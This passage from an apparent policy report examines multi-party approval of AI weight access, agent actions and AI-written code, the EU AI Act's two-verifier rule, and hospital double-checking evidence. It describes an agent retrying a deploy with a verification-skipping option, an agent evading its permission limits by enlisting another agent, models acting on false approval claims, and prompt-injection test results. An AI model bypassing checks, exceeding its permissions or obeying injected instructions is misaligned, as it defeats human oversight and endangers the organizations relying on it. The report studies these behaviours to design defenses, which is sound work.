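The government of the country hosting the data centres can send police or soldiers to seize them, order the company's staff to cooperate, and compel key holders who live in the country to hand over their shares. This is the hardest objection to answer, because most of the outsiders' protection depends on the host government respecting the arrangement.

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly a host government can act. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Lutnick ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including that of foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid the difficulties of complying. RUSI reports that the government cited national security and a disagreement over a possible way around the model's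 safeguards, while SAN attributes the order to concern about foreign users rather than to a specific disclosed flaw.

The government denied access but did not take the weights. But a similar order could forbid a company to deal with a foreign key holder, and the company might then have to break either the law or the authorization scheme. US courts might not protect the company. SAN notes that no court has decided whether the constitutional protection of free speech covers model weights. A lawsuit over the June order relied on narrower arguments about what export-control law covers.

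Keys held abroad protect weights in storage. If releasing the model takes three of five key holders and the host state can legally compel only two, soldiers who capture the disks get only an encrypted file. They would be more likely to get the weights from running servers, which hold them decrypted in memory, unless the enclosures wipe that memory when opened. A government that isn't in a hurry could also leave the servers alone and force the staff to keep using the model.

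Even if outside keys worked perfectly, they would not stop a determined host government for long, because it would still have the chips, researchers and methods to train another model. The cost would be modest for a large state. Outside keys are therefore better seen as a way to delay a seizure and make it visible to other governments. The delay could be valuable if those governments could respond.

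Whether a state would break such an arrangement depends on what it expects to gain. *International Security Applications* includes a simple model of two rival states that can keep an agreement or return to a race. In this model, a 10% risk of catastrophe in the race could keep both states in the agreement. This assumes that the first state to break the agreement would have no more than a 75% chance of winning, and that each state values victory at about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

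As a rough calculation, suppose the existing balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. Breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost the same as keeping it. A slightly higher risk of catastrophe would make keeping the agreement the better choice, while a slightly larger prize would strengthen the case for seizure. Since nobody can measure these values, the model is more useful for showing what would make an agreement stable than for predicting that one would be.

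The same companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describes a case in which a state's key makes matters worse. A state could secretly find a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuse to sign any rule change, so that the other states remain bound while it is free. The report suggests that even the possibility of this could make binding rules unacceptable to important states. An agreement in which states only verify each other's behaviour would probably be more stable, according to the report, because a state that detects cheating can abandon the limits at once. Between rival states, observers may therefore be safer than key holders, provided that they can detect a violation early enough for the other states to respond.

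## Approving AI agents' actions and AI-written code

Keys to the weights control who can run a model, but a model can do harm even if every key holder agreed to run it. Many companies now use models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools. A tool is a program that acts on the agent's request, for example by sending a payment or running a command on a server. A request is a gated action if the tool waits for people to approve it.

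### From request to execution

Suppose an agent that handles a company's bills tries to pay a supplier $40,000, and the company requires two of its three finance managers to approve any payment that large. The agent sends the payment tool a request with the supplier's name, the bank account and the amount. The tool holds the request while the managers review it. Each manager who approves signs the request with a private cryptographic key that the agent cannot access. A separate program, the verifier, then checks the signatures, and the tool pays only if at least two managers' signatures are valid.

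In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define such a check precisely. The signatures must refer to this exact request, so that an attacker can't get approval for a genuine invoice and then change the bank account. They must also be recent, so that he can't reuse an old approval. The signers must include a group that the policy accepts, such as any two of the three managers, and the verifier has to count people rather than signatures so that one manager can't approve a request alone by signing twice.

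Zhu and colleagues use this rule to derive an "authority cut", the smallest number of key holders an attacker must compromise to get a false claim approved. It equals the size of the smallest group the policy accepts, so it is one under a single-signature rule and two under a two-of-three rule. The measure assumes that each key holder controls their own credentials. If two managers share a login, the attacker needs only that login.

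Changes to a production system, the live system that customers use, can go through the same process. Engineers would take the managers' place, and the request would contain the exact command and the database or server it affects. The agent must not control the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which an agent's command to deploy software failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. A verifier therefore has to check each request before it reaches the tool, and every route to the action has to pass through that verifier, because an agent that also has the database password can make the change without anyone's signature.

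Zhu and colleagues tested four models with such a gate on invented tasks, such as paying an expense claim. The models saw a message claiming approval but could not see the true record. When the message was false and the proof of approval was invalid, two of the models requested the action slightly more than half the time, and the other two almost never did. The tool carried out none of these requests, which was certain in advance because the verifier rejects every invalid proof. The experiment therefore mainly shows how often the gate would be needed to stop some models.

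Requiring more signatures makes a false approval harder to obtain, but a false claim still passes if enough signers are compromised, because the verifier checks who signed and not whether the claim is true. Requiring more signatures also does not necessarily make a model more cautious. In another of the tests, one model often requested protected actions even though the attacker had too few signers to produce a valid proof. One model also appeared too cautious under a two-of-three rule, going ahead with fewer than 1% of the justified actions.

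These tasks were synthetic, and the researchers excluded some models from parts of the study for failing control tests, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents make unauthorized requests at work. Separating a model's request from the tool's action is more widely useful, because a company can enforce that separation without knowing how well the model will behave.

### Schemes that collect several signatures

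Some designs from 2026 focus on recording who approved what. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, considers an agent that has halted because its monitoring system keeps detecting a problem. The agent should not be able to restart itself, so a person must decide whether it may continue. The system records the halt, including its cause and a fingerprint of the agent's activity log. The person adds a decision with reasons, then signs the record and the decision together so that any later change to either can be detected.

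For important decisions, the scheme can require k of n people to sign the same record. Fernandez tested this with 7,000 simulated events, split equally among seven scenarios. In one scenario, an attacker held one person's key and forged a second signature, and in another, the same person's signature appeared twice. The verifier gave the correct result every time. This is good evidence that the program counts signatures correctly, but the signers were simulated, so the test did not measure whether real people would understand what they were approving.

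Fernandez also submitted one validly signed decision 1,000 times within the five minutes for which the verifier would accept it. With only a time limit to prevent reuse, the verifier accepted all 1,000 submissions. When it also recorded the decision's unique number, it accepted the first and rejected the other 999. In the payment example, omitting that record would mean paying the same invoice 1,000 times instead of once.

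Fernandez describes the basic scheme as "an accountability mechanism, not an access-control mechanism". A key holder can sign a malicious decision, and the record will prove whose key signed it. Requiring several signatures prevents one malicious key holder from acting alone, but the system still goes ahead if enough key holders agree to a bad decision. The record can discourage misconduct by people who expect an investigation. It is less useful against someone who has stolen a key, because it identifies the key's owner instead of the thief.

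The scheme addresses one weakness of ordinary approval software. The agent's system cannot change the list of authorized signers, and any change to the list needs its own signed decision.

Approval is harder to trace when agents delegate work to one another. A manager might ask one agent to settle the month's accounts. That agent might ask a second to sort the invoices, and the second might ask a third to make the payments. The third agent has no simple way to check that a person authorized its instructions. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes Human Delegation Provenance, a protocol developed at the company Helixar to address this problem. It attaches a signed digital token to the task, recording who authorized it and within what limits. The system adds a signed entry each time an agent passes the work on, so any agent in the chain can check the whole record.

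In the first version, two people can approve a task jointly only in sequence. One issues a token, and the other issues a second token that refers to it. Dalugoda plans to add M-of-N approval, which is the same as k-of-n, so that several people can authorize a task without waiting for one another. Independent signing could also make approvers more careful if the system hid their answers from one another, because an approver who knows that a colleague has agreed may examine the task less closely.

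HDP records limits but relies on the payment tool to enforce them by checking the token and refusing any request outside those limits. This can require judgement. For example, if the manager wrote "pay our usual suppliers", it is unclear whether that covers a familiar supplier with a new bank account. A program can more easily enforce a narrow authorization that names an amount and an account, but people then have to approve actions more often.

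Signatures also give the signers no stake in the result. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard that adds one. When an agent needs access to a customer's money before anyone can check the result, as in trading, an underwriter can assess the risk and promise to reimburse certain losses. The underwriter may also require the agent's provider to put up collateral before the money moves. An underwriter who will have to pay for a mistake has a strong reason to read the request, which a busy colleague may not have. This works best for losses that money can repair, so it would protect poorly against the release of a dangerous model.

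### Who the two parties are when a model writes the code

Software companies have long used a form of two-party approval for code. A programmer submits a set of proposed changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it is merged into the shared code. SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry framework for protecting software from tampering, requires at its highest level that two "trusted persons" agree to every change to protected code. They can be the submitter and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must approve the final version, so a programmer cannot get a harmless change approved and then add something else.

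SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. An AI reviewer can point out flaws, but its approval does not count as one of the two required from trusted persons. If a model writes a change and submits it through its own account, two people therefore have to review it. If an engineer submits the same change under her own name, she counts as one of the two, and only one colleague has to review it.

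An engineer who submits code she has barely read can thus technically comply with the rule even though only one person has examined the change. Companies could avoid this by marking model-written code and requiring the engineer to state that she has reviewed it. Alternatively, they could always require two reviewers for model-written changes to important code. That would take up a lot of reviewers' time if models wrote most of the code, so it makes sense only for a small part of the codebase, such as the software that controls access to weights.

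The framework also lets an organization exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review, such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside software a program relies on. To qualify, a robot must be set up so that no one can influence its identity or code alone. This condition works better for a simple program than for an AI agent, whose behaviour also depends on the text it reads. An attacker might redirect a coding agent without changing its code by leaving instructions in a bug report, a technique called prompt injection. An organization should therefore be very reluctant to exempt a general coding agent.

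By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from low single digits in February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* took the figure from a paper Anthropic published in June. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, drawing on the same paper, reports that an automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says that review had become a bottleneck and that customers reported many pull requests getting "skims rather than deep reads".

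*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* gives the fullest account of who must approve what. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes that the company sorts its code by risk. It requires strict human approval for some codebases and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Elsewhere, Claude can review and merge changes. Several agents with narrow tasks examine each pull request. The company logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people check a sample weighted towards the riskier approvals.

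Clinton says human accountability remains central, and a person does answer for the whole system. But checking a sample of changes afterwards is not multi-party authorization of each change. A change that Claude wrote, reviewed and merged without a person would not satisfy SLSA's two-party rule unless the company used the robot exemption. Merging without a person may be reasonable for an internal tool that is easy to repair. Clinton does not list the codebases that require human approval, so it is unclear whether they include all the software that protects the weights.

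Some evidence suggests that the automated reviewers find real problems. Clinton estimates that they would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai service and missed the rest. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. At first, Anthropic lets new reviewers only suggest comments for a person to approve. It also tests them by inserting malicious changes, but Clinton does not give the results, which would be better evidence of whether the reviewers can detect sabotage than the number of comments.

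One incident shows why two agents do not always count as two parties. An Anthropic agent that investigated faults could write reports and post messages but could not deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the push. Each agent had limited permissions, but one could get around its limits by asking the other for help. Clinton concludes that when a company decides what an agent can do, it must take into account the agent's access to other agents.

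### What steady merge and revert rates can show

Outside Anthropic, He and colleagues (July 2026) reported on 802 developers whose pull requests rose to 2.09 times the baseline. The merge rate, which is the share of proposed changes that reviewers accept, stayed flat. So did the rate of reverts, which undo merged changes, usually because something went wrong.

The result is mildly reassuring. If the additional code had been much worse, attentive reviewers should have rejected more of it, and users or automated tests should have found more faults afterwards. A sharp rise in reverts would have been clear evidence of trouble.

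However, one would also expect a flat merge rate if reviewers approved almost everything without reading it closely. Suppose a team used to receive 100 pull requests a month, merge 80 and revert two. With 209 requests and the same rates, it would merge about 167 and revert about four. Unless the team spent more total time on reviews, each request would get less than half as much attention on average, and this would not show up in either rate.

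Counting reverts also reveals some faults much better than others. A change that breaks the login page will probably be reverted within hours, but a subtle security flaw, the kind a saboteur would choose, may remain for years. A team may also repair a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. A company could measure review quality more directly by planting known flaws in pull requests and recording how many the reviewers find, or by tracing security bugs discovered later back to the reviews that missed them.

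### Approval fatigue

Coding agents ask for permission far more often than programmers ask for code review. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) in March, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, required approval by default for every file it wrote and every command it ran. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's account of how it built an automated alternative. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

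A high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The ways users avoid these requests are more worrying. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Most of those rules were broad enough to permit practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

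Anthropic also tested attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, during each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in a test environment, so they had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing serious could happen. A programmer connected to her company's customer database would probably be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automated check did better. But the artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, because the setting did not change. This decline suggests that a second signature loses much of its value if the signer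 has to give it dozens of times a day.

Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of these rejections surely reflected a preference for another approach rather than a concern about safety. Even so, a plan gives the reviewer context that a single command lacks, and it arrives before the work starts. A company could ask two people to approve the plan for a risky change. The gate would then have to check that each command stays within the plan, because an agent may depart from it after approval.

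### An AI as the second approver

The automated alternative, called auto mode, uses another AI model to judge an agent's actions. Simple operations such as reading a file go ahead without a check. A fast classifier screens riskier ones, and if it flags an action, the model reasons through the case more carefully and makes the final decision. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the classifier directly.

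If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands decisions back to the user. An agent inside Anthropic once tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

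The main results compare as follows.

| Test | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands in the tester study | 13.6% blocked | 89% blocked |
| Real sessions, already flagged for review, with serious harm the user had not explicitly requested | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded its instructions | Not measured | 17% missed |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees | Not measured | 0.4% wrongly blocked |

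The tester study is the strongest evidence for using an AI approver. The model's performance stayed the same however long the session lasted. It can also check every command without delaying the work much, which a person could not do. The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different kinds of work, and because another model, not a person, graded the harm.

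Judging roughly from Anthropic's figures, requiring both human and AI approval would have blocked only slightly more dangerous commands than AI approval alone. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those 116. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had been as likely to catch these commands as any others, they would have refused about 16. The numbers are small, so this is weak evidence, but the testers seem to have missed the same difficult cases as the classifier.

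The figures are evidence against adding routine human approval to the AI check, but not against having people carefully review a few important actions. The testers knew little about the project and had no particular reason to expect danger. An engineer who receives one request a week to change a production database, and has time to examine it, is in a very different position.

The AI approver missed 17%, or about nine, of the 52 real actions, which were not planted for a test. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to have the code's history overwritten. Two human approvers could make the same mistake, but either could ask the user what she meant.

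In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, an outside group that studies AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and it also improved on attacks the company had not seen. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not predict how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks switched off, which left almost nothing for an approver to catch. The test is more informative about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with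 OpenAI's Auto-review mode, a reduction of about 70%. An automated reviewer may therefore help more when the agent itself is easier to mislead. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review that might perform differently.

A more basic objection is that the reviewer may not be independent, because in auto mode one Claude model approves the actions of another. Similar training could give both models the same blind spot or hidden aim. Clinton argues that reviewers with narrow tasks and separate context do not share biases and blind spots. That seems too strong, since the underlying model may still be the same, but these measures should reduce shared errors, particularly when only one agent has read a malicious document. Using a model from another company would give more independence, though both models may have learned from much of the same public text.

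Auto mode also checks the agent rather than the person using it. The classifier treats the user's instructions as the main evidence that an action is authorized. It blocks some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them, but the user can leave auto mode or run the command herself. This is sensible for a programmer who wants protection from her agent's mistakes, but it does little against an insider who wants to steal something. To stop the insider, the tool itself would have to refuse the command until someone else approved it.

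An administrator can also add rules for the classifier or turn auto mode off for a whole organization, so these settings need the same two-person protection as a list of human approvers.

These weaknesses matter less if the AI reviewer can refuse an action but cannot give the final approval for an irreversible one. In routine work, the agent would respond to a refusal by finding another method or asking the user. A short list of actions, such as deleting production data or changing who can access the weights, would still require approval from two people, who would see any objection the AI reviewer had raised. Anthropic recommends part of this, advising users to still review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

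## Europe's two-verifier rule and the evidence on double-checking

The European Union requires a two-person check for one kind of AI output. Article 14(5) of its AI Act bars an organization from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a security camera, until at least two people have verified it. Like other two-person schemes, the rule rests on the assumption that a second person will catch what the first misses. Hospitals have relied on the same assumption for decades when two nurses check a medicine, and researchers have measured how well it holds.

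### Which systems the rule covers

Article 14(5) applies to the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)*, a law firm's copy of the list, lists these as "remote biometric identification systems". The category excludes systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, such as face recognition that unlocks a phone.

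In the European Commission's published examples, whether the rule covers a system depends largely on whether people take an active part in their own identification. If a club compares faces in footage from a stadium's wall cameras with a database to find people who fought in the stands, the rule covers the system because the spectators did nothing to take part. It does not cover a camera at the gate that looks for banned supporters, because people have to step in front of that camera to get in. The rule also covers a system that identifies a suspected burglar from a camera on private property and one that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive.

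The distinction makes sense for people who have registered their faces to get in faster. It is less convincing for the gate camera, which could get an innocent supporter turned away without a second verifier checking the face match.

The EU AI Act does not require two verifiers for most high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, lists education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the areas where the Act classifies systems as high-risk. These systems need human oversight, but one person may provide it. Article 14(5), which contains the two-verifier rule, also does not cover access to model weights or an agent's request to make a payment.

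### What the Act asks of the verifiers

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires at least two "natural persons" to verify and confirm an identification "separately". Each of them must have the competence, training and authority that the task needs.

"Natural persons" are human beings, so an AI reviewer cannot be one of the two. The rule restricts any "action or decision" that the deployer, the organization using the system, bases on the identification. The stadium's system may therefore search the footage and report matches on its own, but banning someone based on a match is a gated action, which the club may not take until two people have confirmed the match. The system's supplier must either build in measures to ensure this confirmation happens or specify measures for the club to adopt.

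How strict the rule is depends on the word "separately", which Article 14 does not define. According to the relevant recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act that Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, the two people may come from one or more organizations and one of them may be the person operating the system, so both can report to the same manager. The more sensible reading is that each person must examine the evidence and reach a conclusion, because someone who only agrees with a colleague has not verified anything. On a lax reading, the second person could simply click "confirm" under the first person's name.

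Article 14 does not set a qualification or a number of training hours, but its general provisions on oversight give some guidance. An overseer must, among other things, be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. For face matches, competence would presumably include knowing how a blurred image or an old photograph affects the result. Authority should at least mean that a verifier can reject a match without asking a superior. A guard who must justify every rejection to the manager who wants the ban has little authority in practice.

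### Police, borders and the start date

The two-verifier requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police systems are therefore not automatically exempt, and the requirement could apply to police in one country but not in another.

An exemption is easiest to justify when time is short, such as when officers are looking for an armed suspect. But the recital justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match, which can be worse when the police act on it than when a football club does. An exemption limited to emergencies would fit this reasoning better. Several of the Commission's examples, such as finding a terrorist who is living undercover, are police work. If governments use the exemption widely, the rule will mainly bind companies and other organizations outside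 these fields.

The two-verifier rule in Article 14(5) does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for this and the other requirements on Annex III systems. It gives delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision as one reason for the changes.

Systems already on the market or in use by that date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterward. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under this Act alone, a private club that installs its cameras in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change their design could therefore keep banning people after a single check.

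### One match, two verifiers

Suppose the stadium's system matches a man throwing a flare to a supporter in the club's database. The camera operator compares the footage with the database photograph and confirms the match. A colleague in another room receives the same footage and photograph but not the operator's answer. If she also confirms the match, the club can act.

If she rejects the match, the club has only one confirmation and cannot ban the man based on the identification. It could still rely on other evidence, such as a ticket for that seat in his name. Article 14 contains no procedure for settling a disagreement, but "at least two" does not seem to rule out a third verifier. Using one is reasonable if the club decides in advance that a third person will settle every disagreement, but much less reasonable if a manager keeps asking people until two of them say yes.

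In a hypothetical example, the system reports 1,000 matches, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Verifiers working alone each confirm 90% of the right matches and 10% of the wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. A verifier who has seen a colleague's "yes" is more easily persuaded, and confirms 98% of the right matches and 50% of the wrong ones.

| Arrangement | Wrong matches confirmed, of 100 | Right matches confirmed, of 900 |
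|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10 | 810 |
| Two verifiers, answers hidden | 1 | 729 |
| Two verifiers, the second sees the first's answer | 5 | 794 |
| Two verifiers, answers hidden, and a third settles disagreements | About 3 | 875 |

Showing the second verifier the first answer removes nearly half of the protection she could have added. It also lets more right matches through, so the club may think the procedure is working well. Adding a third verifier recovers most of the right matches with fewer added errors. If the manager instead keeps asking people, up to five, until two agree, the club will confirm about eight of the 100 wrong matches, almost as many as with one verifier.

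The two verifiers are not fully independent even if they never speak, because both know that the system has reported a match. The club could instead show each of them the footage beside six photographs, without marking the system's match, and ask which person, if any, appears in the footage. The other five would have to look similar to the system's match, which would otherwise stand out because it will often be the closest face in the database.

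### What trials of double-checking found

The largest body of evidence on second human checks comes from hospitals. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in which two people checked details such as a medicine's name and dose before a patient received it. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant effect, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule. No study measured harm to patients. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to show that double-checking reduces errors or harm.

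The largest trial covered 129,234 doses over 46 weeks on three Australian wards for elderly patients. Staff made 2.98 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. At those rates, double-checking prevented about one recorded error for every 1,160 doses. However, errors became less frequent on all the wards during the trial, and some kinds were recorded only if staff chose to report them.

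A second trial, of 5,238 insulin injections, found no statistically significant reduction in errors from double-checking once the researchers allowed for the same nurses giving many of the injections. Before that adjustment, the odds of an error were 28% lower with a double check. Nurses in the double-check group reported errors anonymously, while the researchers searched medical records for errors in the other group. This difference probably made double-checking look better than it was.

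In the third trial, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient, and the researchers planted two errors. All the pairs told to double-check noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the single-check group. Only 33% of the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the single-check group. The groups were small and handled different drugs, so the second nurse may not explain the whole difference.

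A wrong drug may be obvious from the label, but finding a wrong dose can take a calculation. Observers of 2,000 doses at a British children's hospital found that nurses double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time. They double-checked the dose calculation least often, only 30% of the time.

Other results are more favourable. In a Finnish hospital, after statistical adjustment, the odds of an error were less than half as high for double-checked doses as for other doses. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of public and private hospitals, found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked. Neither study assigned the checks at random, so nurses may have double-checked more often when they had time to work carefully.

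Insufficient evidence of a benefit is also different from evidence that there is none. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking "is not an effective intervention", a stronger claim than they made. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices agrees in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that good studies are scarce, but defends the judicious use of independent checks. This position is reasonable, particularly for rare and catastrophic errors, which are hard to detect in trials of this size.

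### Separate checks and checks done together

In an independent double check, each nurse examines the order and the medicine without hints from the other. In a "primed" check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by saying "this is five milligrams, isn't it?" Koyama and colleagues explain that a second person can catch a lapse peculiar to the first, such as a moment of distraction. When the cause lies outside both people, as with illegible handwriting, the second person is more likely to catch the error if nobody has told them what the writing is supposed to say. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished the two kinds of check.

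In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital's written policy required independent double checks for most medicines and explained how to do them. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, nurses did a primed check on 92.5% and an independent check on only 1%. The rest had an incomplete check or none.

The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without a complete one. These rates are high partly because any departure from the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error. The result is evidence that primed checks add little, but the comparison group was only 231 doses. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth. They provide almost no evidence about independent checks, because the nurses did so few.

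Each compulsory check also took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

Double-checking seemed to help more when nurses chose to do it. For medicines where double-checking was optional, the error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a double check and 37 without. Almost all of these checks were primed too. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a check, so a second opinion may help most when the first person is unsure. But nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking. The analysis adjusted for several such differences but could have missed others.

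Two signatures are therefore poor evidence of two separate checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a more recent review, makes the same point and lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons staff do not follow the rules. According to research that Koyama and colleagues cite, routine can dull attention, and each checker may leave responsibility to the other, as Sagan feared guards would. A junior nurse may also hesitate to correct a senior one, as observers saw in the study with the simulated patient.

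Whoever enforces Article 14(5) faces the same problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts simple checklists with resource-intensive tests of whether oversight works. The Sydney hospital would have done well on a checklist, since two nurses completed a check for 93.5% of the compulsory doses, but badly on a test of whether the nurses checked independently. A regulator could get more useful evidence by planting false matches in the stadium's system and counting how many both verifiers confirmed.

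### Deference to the machine

In the hospital studies, the hint came from a colleague. When two people verify an AI system's output, both get their first hint from the system. The AI Act calls the tendency to over-rely on a system's output "automation bias" and requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness may help, but it does not make the two verifiers independent of the system.

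Some evidence suggests that people rely on software in this way. Nurses in Sydney who used electronic medication records had 28% lower odds of doing a compulsory double check than those who used paper. They may have trusted the software to catch mistakes, or the check may have been harder to fit into their work. The software testers who let most of the planted dangerous commands through were also judging a machine's request, but inattention could explain that result equally well. Neither case involved face matches or experienced verifiers.

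It would help if verifiers recorded their own judgement before they saw the system's confidence score. Deferring to the system would then require them to change a recorded answer, and the organization could see how often they did.

For some tasks, a machine may be a better second checker than a person. In a study of 12 rural US hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite a double check, compared with 16 of 23 with a single check and 4 of 12 with a bar-code scanner. The samples are small, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. But a scanner compares a code with the order in the same way every time, regardless of a senior colleague's opinion. Software should likewise do the exact comparisons in an AI approval, such as whether a program's fingerprint matches the approved one, and people should judge the purpose of the request.

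### Mistakes and bribes

The nurses in these studies had nothing to gain from letting an error through, so the results are poor evidence about corruption. Banks and public offices often use the same rule, called the "four-eyes principle", to make officials harder to bribe. A briber then has to persuade two people. But two officials can also reassure each other and share the blame, which might make them more willing to accept a bribe. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the size of the bribe, the penalty and how well the officials know each other.

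Letting the second official see the first one's answer before checking would make the two-verifier rule less effective against bribery as well as mistakes. If the second official usually accepts that answer, a briber needs to pay only the first. Hiding the answer would also help against bribery, particularly if the first official does not know who the second will be.

### Which findings carry over to frontier AI

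The error rates in these studies come from nurses, not from people approving copies of model weights or agents' commands, so they do not transfer to AI companies. The gap between the written rule and the actual check probably does, because interruptions, heavy workloads and a shortage of second checkers also occur outside hospitals. An AI company whose staff approve requests all day should expect some of them to rely on a colleague's word. This strengthens the case for approval software that hides each person's answer from the other.

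The difference between noticing a wrong drug and noticing a wrong dose may also apply to code review, though the evidence there is thinner. If so, two reviewers would be good at spotting a change to the wrong file but much worse at finding a subtle flaw that takes reasoning to detect.

Nurses can also compare the medicine with a prescription. Someone approving access to weights has a similar reference if the request names a repair job, a machine and an end time. A reviewer of AI-written code usually has none and has to work out whether the code is right. Double-checking had uncertain benefits even where the right answer was written down, so a company should not assume that a second code reviewer adds much until it has tested reviewers with planted flaws.

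The better results for optional checks apply only to honest mistakes. An engineer who is unsure about a change should be able to get a second reviewer easily, but an engineer who plans to steal the weights won't ask for one. Companies therefore need compulsory checks against theft, even if optional checks turn out to be better at catching errors.

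## Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it strains

People have proposed borrowing more from nuclear history than the two-person rule. Sam Altman and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has promoted the peaceful use of nuclear technology since 1957. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to the nuclear domain for lessons about governing AI. Only some of the objections to this broader comparison also apply to two-person control.

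### The debate over the nuclear analogy

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) rejects the proposed agency on the grounds that AI and nuclear technology are too different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a similar case, stressing that AI is a general-purpose technology. It argues that the analogy makes people too hopeful about stopping models from spreading, and focuses too much on weapons and too little on AI's economic benefits. A government can treat almost any private request for weapons-grade uranium as suspicious, whereas most requests to an AI model are for ordinary work.

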